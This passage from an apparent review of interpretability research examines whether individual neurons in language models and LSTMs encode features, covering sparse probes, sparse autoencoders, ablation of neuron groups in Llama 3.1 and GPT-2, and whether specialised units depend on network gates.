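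Researchers usually judge a ranking of units by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov instead gave each probe the units chosen by the other methods, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these combinations, one probe could do better with randomly chosen units, or even the lowest-ranked ones, than the other probe did with its own top-ranked units. A high score can therefore come from a good probe rather than well-chosen units.

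They then altered the chosen units. The units ranked highest by average activation did not give the best probe scores, but altering them had the greatest effect on the model's predictions about the property. The units that encoded a property therefore only partly overlapped with those the model used. This favours the approach of Lakretz and colleagues, who found their number units by removing them and then worked out what they stored.

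### Probes limited to a few units

Hahn and Baroni compared the best single unit with the full state, but did not test groups of intermediate size. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) varied the group size $k$ using *sparse probes*, which can read at most $k$ units. If accuracy is already high at $k = 1$, one unit is enough to predict the feature. If accuracy rises much further by $k = 10$, the information is spread over several units.

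They tested more than 100 features in seven transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their units came from the transformers' feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs. The results varied with depth:

- In early layers, small groups of polysemantic units together represented phrases such as "social security".
- In middle layers, some single units seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as whether the text was Python code.

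Gurnee and colleagues wrote that they could not yet obtain conclusive evidence for a dedicated unit. Larger models needed fewer units per feature on average, but there was no single trend. Some features gained their own unit as models grew, some split into narrower features, and many didn't change. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had found similar variety among parts of speech, with interjections concentrated in a few units and verbs spread over many.

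A sparse probe's errors can help correct a unit's label. If a probe for French text detects nearly all the French but also many other passages, the unit may respond to something broader or to several things. If nearly all its detections are correct but it misses much of the French, the unit may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features share units because of superposition, researchers can look for the features' directions instead of interpreting the units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to find such directions. It converts the model's activations $x$ into a longer list of feature values $f$, then reconstructs the activations from them:

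$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the values in $f$ at zero. Suppose one unit stores the difference between two features that rarely occur together. An autoencoder can separate them by using one feature for the unit's positive values and another for its negative values.

Poor descriptions of single units were one reason for the change. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) recount an attempt to describe all 307,200 MLP units of GPT-2 XL with GPT-4. A language model was then run again to try to predict each unit's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 units, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

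Autoencoders never reconstruct activations exactly, so their features leave out some of the model's computation. One feature can also split into several narrower ones. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction, a feature may describe the activations well without mattering to the model's output. Feldhus and Kopf also cite results in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

### Grammatical agreement in a transformer

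Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reconsidered whether researchers needed to abandon units. They studied how the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 predicts a verb after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". The sentences closely resemble those Lakretz and colleagues gave their LSTM.

They estimated how much each unit affects the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verbs, kept the units with the largest effects, and fixed the others at their average activations. They judged whether each set of units was *faithful* and *complete*. A set is faithful if it preserves the model's preference for the correct verb when all other units are fixed at their averages. It is complete if fixing its own units at their averages removes that preference.

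A set of about 200 MLP units was almost perfectly faithful and complete, and sparse autoencoders needed about as many features. Earlier comparisons put units at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, where a weight matrix has already mixed the units together. When the same method was used to choose coordinates, sets of output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than sets of units. This is good evidence that the activation function makes individual coordinates more meaningful, because the model and task were the same in both cases.

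The figure of 200 can't be compared directly with the LSTM's two number units. Arora and colleagues counted every unit they had to keep, and counted the same unit separately at each position in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues counted only units whose individual removal seriously harmed agreement, and did not report how many LSTM units would preserve agreement if all the others were held at their averages.

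Single units in Llama can still have large effects. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-trained version of the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. By rescaling one unit associated with state capitals, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This resembles clamping the sentiment unit, but here they measured the effect over a set of questions.

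### Groups of units found without a chosen task

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* began with the units, as Bau and colleagues had done for translation, rather than with tasks that people had chosen, as Arora and colleagues had done. The researchers used ten million prompts to estimate which MLP units of the same Llama model most affected each prediction. They linked units that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would explain, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups of at most 128 units.

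They tested the groups on new prompts, with three requirements for any chosen set of layers:

- **Necessity:** setting the group's units to zero must change the prediction considerably.
- **Sufficiency:** setting the other MLP units in those layers to zero must change it very little.
- **Importance of the layers:** setting the group and the other units to zero together must also change the prediction considerably. Otherwise, passing the sufficiency test would mean nothing.

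A few units that are important for many different prompts stayed on in the last two tests. The researchers measured changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. If the model is certain of a token and an intervention halves its probability, the divergence is 0.69. They counted a change as considerable if the divergence was at least 0.7 and as small if it was at most 0.2.

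Thousands of groups of units passed the test on some prompts. One group makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Keeping only its six units and four of the always-important ones, out of all 86,016 MLP units in the six layers involved, had little effect on the prediction. Another group, with 32 units in eight layers, helps the model close parentheses.

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The comparison is needed because the researchers tried many groups and sets of layers on each prompt, so some would pass by luck. The 10.3% includes prompts for which a group accounted for the contribution of only one layer. When a group had to account for at least twelve layers, the share fell to 3.3%.

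The method left nearly 90% of prompts unexplained. Small groups of units may still handle some of these prompts, because the method examines only the last position in a prompt and can miss rare behaviours. The researchers suggest that models may use small groups of units for frequent tasks that need exact answers, which fits the argument that important and common features get dedicated space. However, they note that their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

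Redundancy varied between groups, so the effect of removing a single unit depends on the behaviour, even within one network. Removing any one unit from the group for "an" had little effect, but removing one unit from a group that copies a name from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Making a unit's reading repeatable

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured a unit's response relative to a stated population of texts. To study Python's "for" loops in a language model for code, he generated prompts with "for" in a loop and others with "for" elsewhere, such as in a comment. A unit's reading is its average activation on the loop prompts minus its average on the others, divided by its usual spread on ordinary code. A reading of 2 means that the unit's average activation is two usual spreads higher when "for" is in a loop than when it is elsewhere.

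He generated all the prompts twice to see how much the readings change by chance. Across 188 features of Python, the two sets of readings had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 would mean identical proportions. But changing the mix of surrounding code, such as its length and nesting, changed the readings more than twice as much as generating new prompts did. This measures the size of the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found with BERT.

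Wilam also removed the 5% of units (7,373) with the largest readings for each of 16 features after which grammar determines the next token. For 14 of the features, this raised the prediction error more than removing random sets of the same size did on average. The units that respond to a feature therefore tend to matter for it as a group, but removing so many at once shows little about any one unit.

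His design would also suit the quotation cell. The two sets would be dialogue inside and outside quotation marks, and ordinary text would show how much the cell's activation usually varies.

Even when a unit reliably tracks a property of the input, the model may not depend on it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) described a unit in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small whose activation clearly indicates when the text is hard to predict. Setting the unit to zero changed the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%. Balogh compared it to a counter that displays the result of a vote without affecting it.

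That average could hide opposite effects on different tokens, though. Removing a group of five units that includes this one raised perplexity by only 0.2% overall, but by 2.4% on less predictable tokens, while lowering it by 0.4% on the most predictable ones. The effect of removing the single unit needs to be measured separately on these two kinds of token before anyone can conclude that the model does not use it.

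### Which results apply to LSTMs

The warnings about averages and about searching only one kind of text apply to any network, because they concern how units are tested. Karpathy and colleagues showed their quotation cell on a single novel, and Radford and colleagues' network did worse the less a text resembled the reviews it was trained on.

The finding that random directions look as meaningful as units may not apply to LSTMs. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, whereas the BERT values that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied have no gates or activation functions of their own. Zhou and colleagues' control could settle this for a text network. The test would compare the best unit's score for detecting quotations with the best coordinate's score after each of many rotations of the hidden state.

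Morcos and colleagues' selectivity formula does not work for LSTMs, because it requires activations that are never negative. If a sentiment unit averages 0.5 on favourable reviews and −0.4 on unfavourable ones, the formula gives 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, when the maximum should be 1. Wilam avoided this problem by dividing the difference between the averages by the unit's usual spread.

The weak link between selectivity and importance has a parallel in recurrent networks, since the most selective letter units in Bowers and colleagues' network were not the most important.

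The results on groups of units are harder to apply to transformers. A transformer can attend to the subject "boys" when it predicts the verb, whereas an LSTM has to keep the subject's grammatical number in memory. Erasing a memory value in an LSTM at one word therefore affects every later word until the network writes the value again, and a test that examines only the last word would miss how the network carried the number there.

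Newer recurrent models could help test the argument that separate gates cause specialised units. In Mamba, each stored value has its own decay factor, so the argument should apply there too. The xLSTM, a revised LSTM, can combine layers in which every cell has its own gates with layers in which one forget gate controls a whole table of stored values. If the argument is right, specialised units should be more common in the layers where cells have their own gates.
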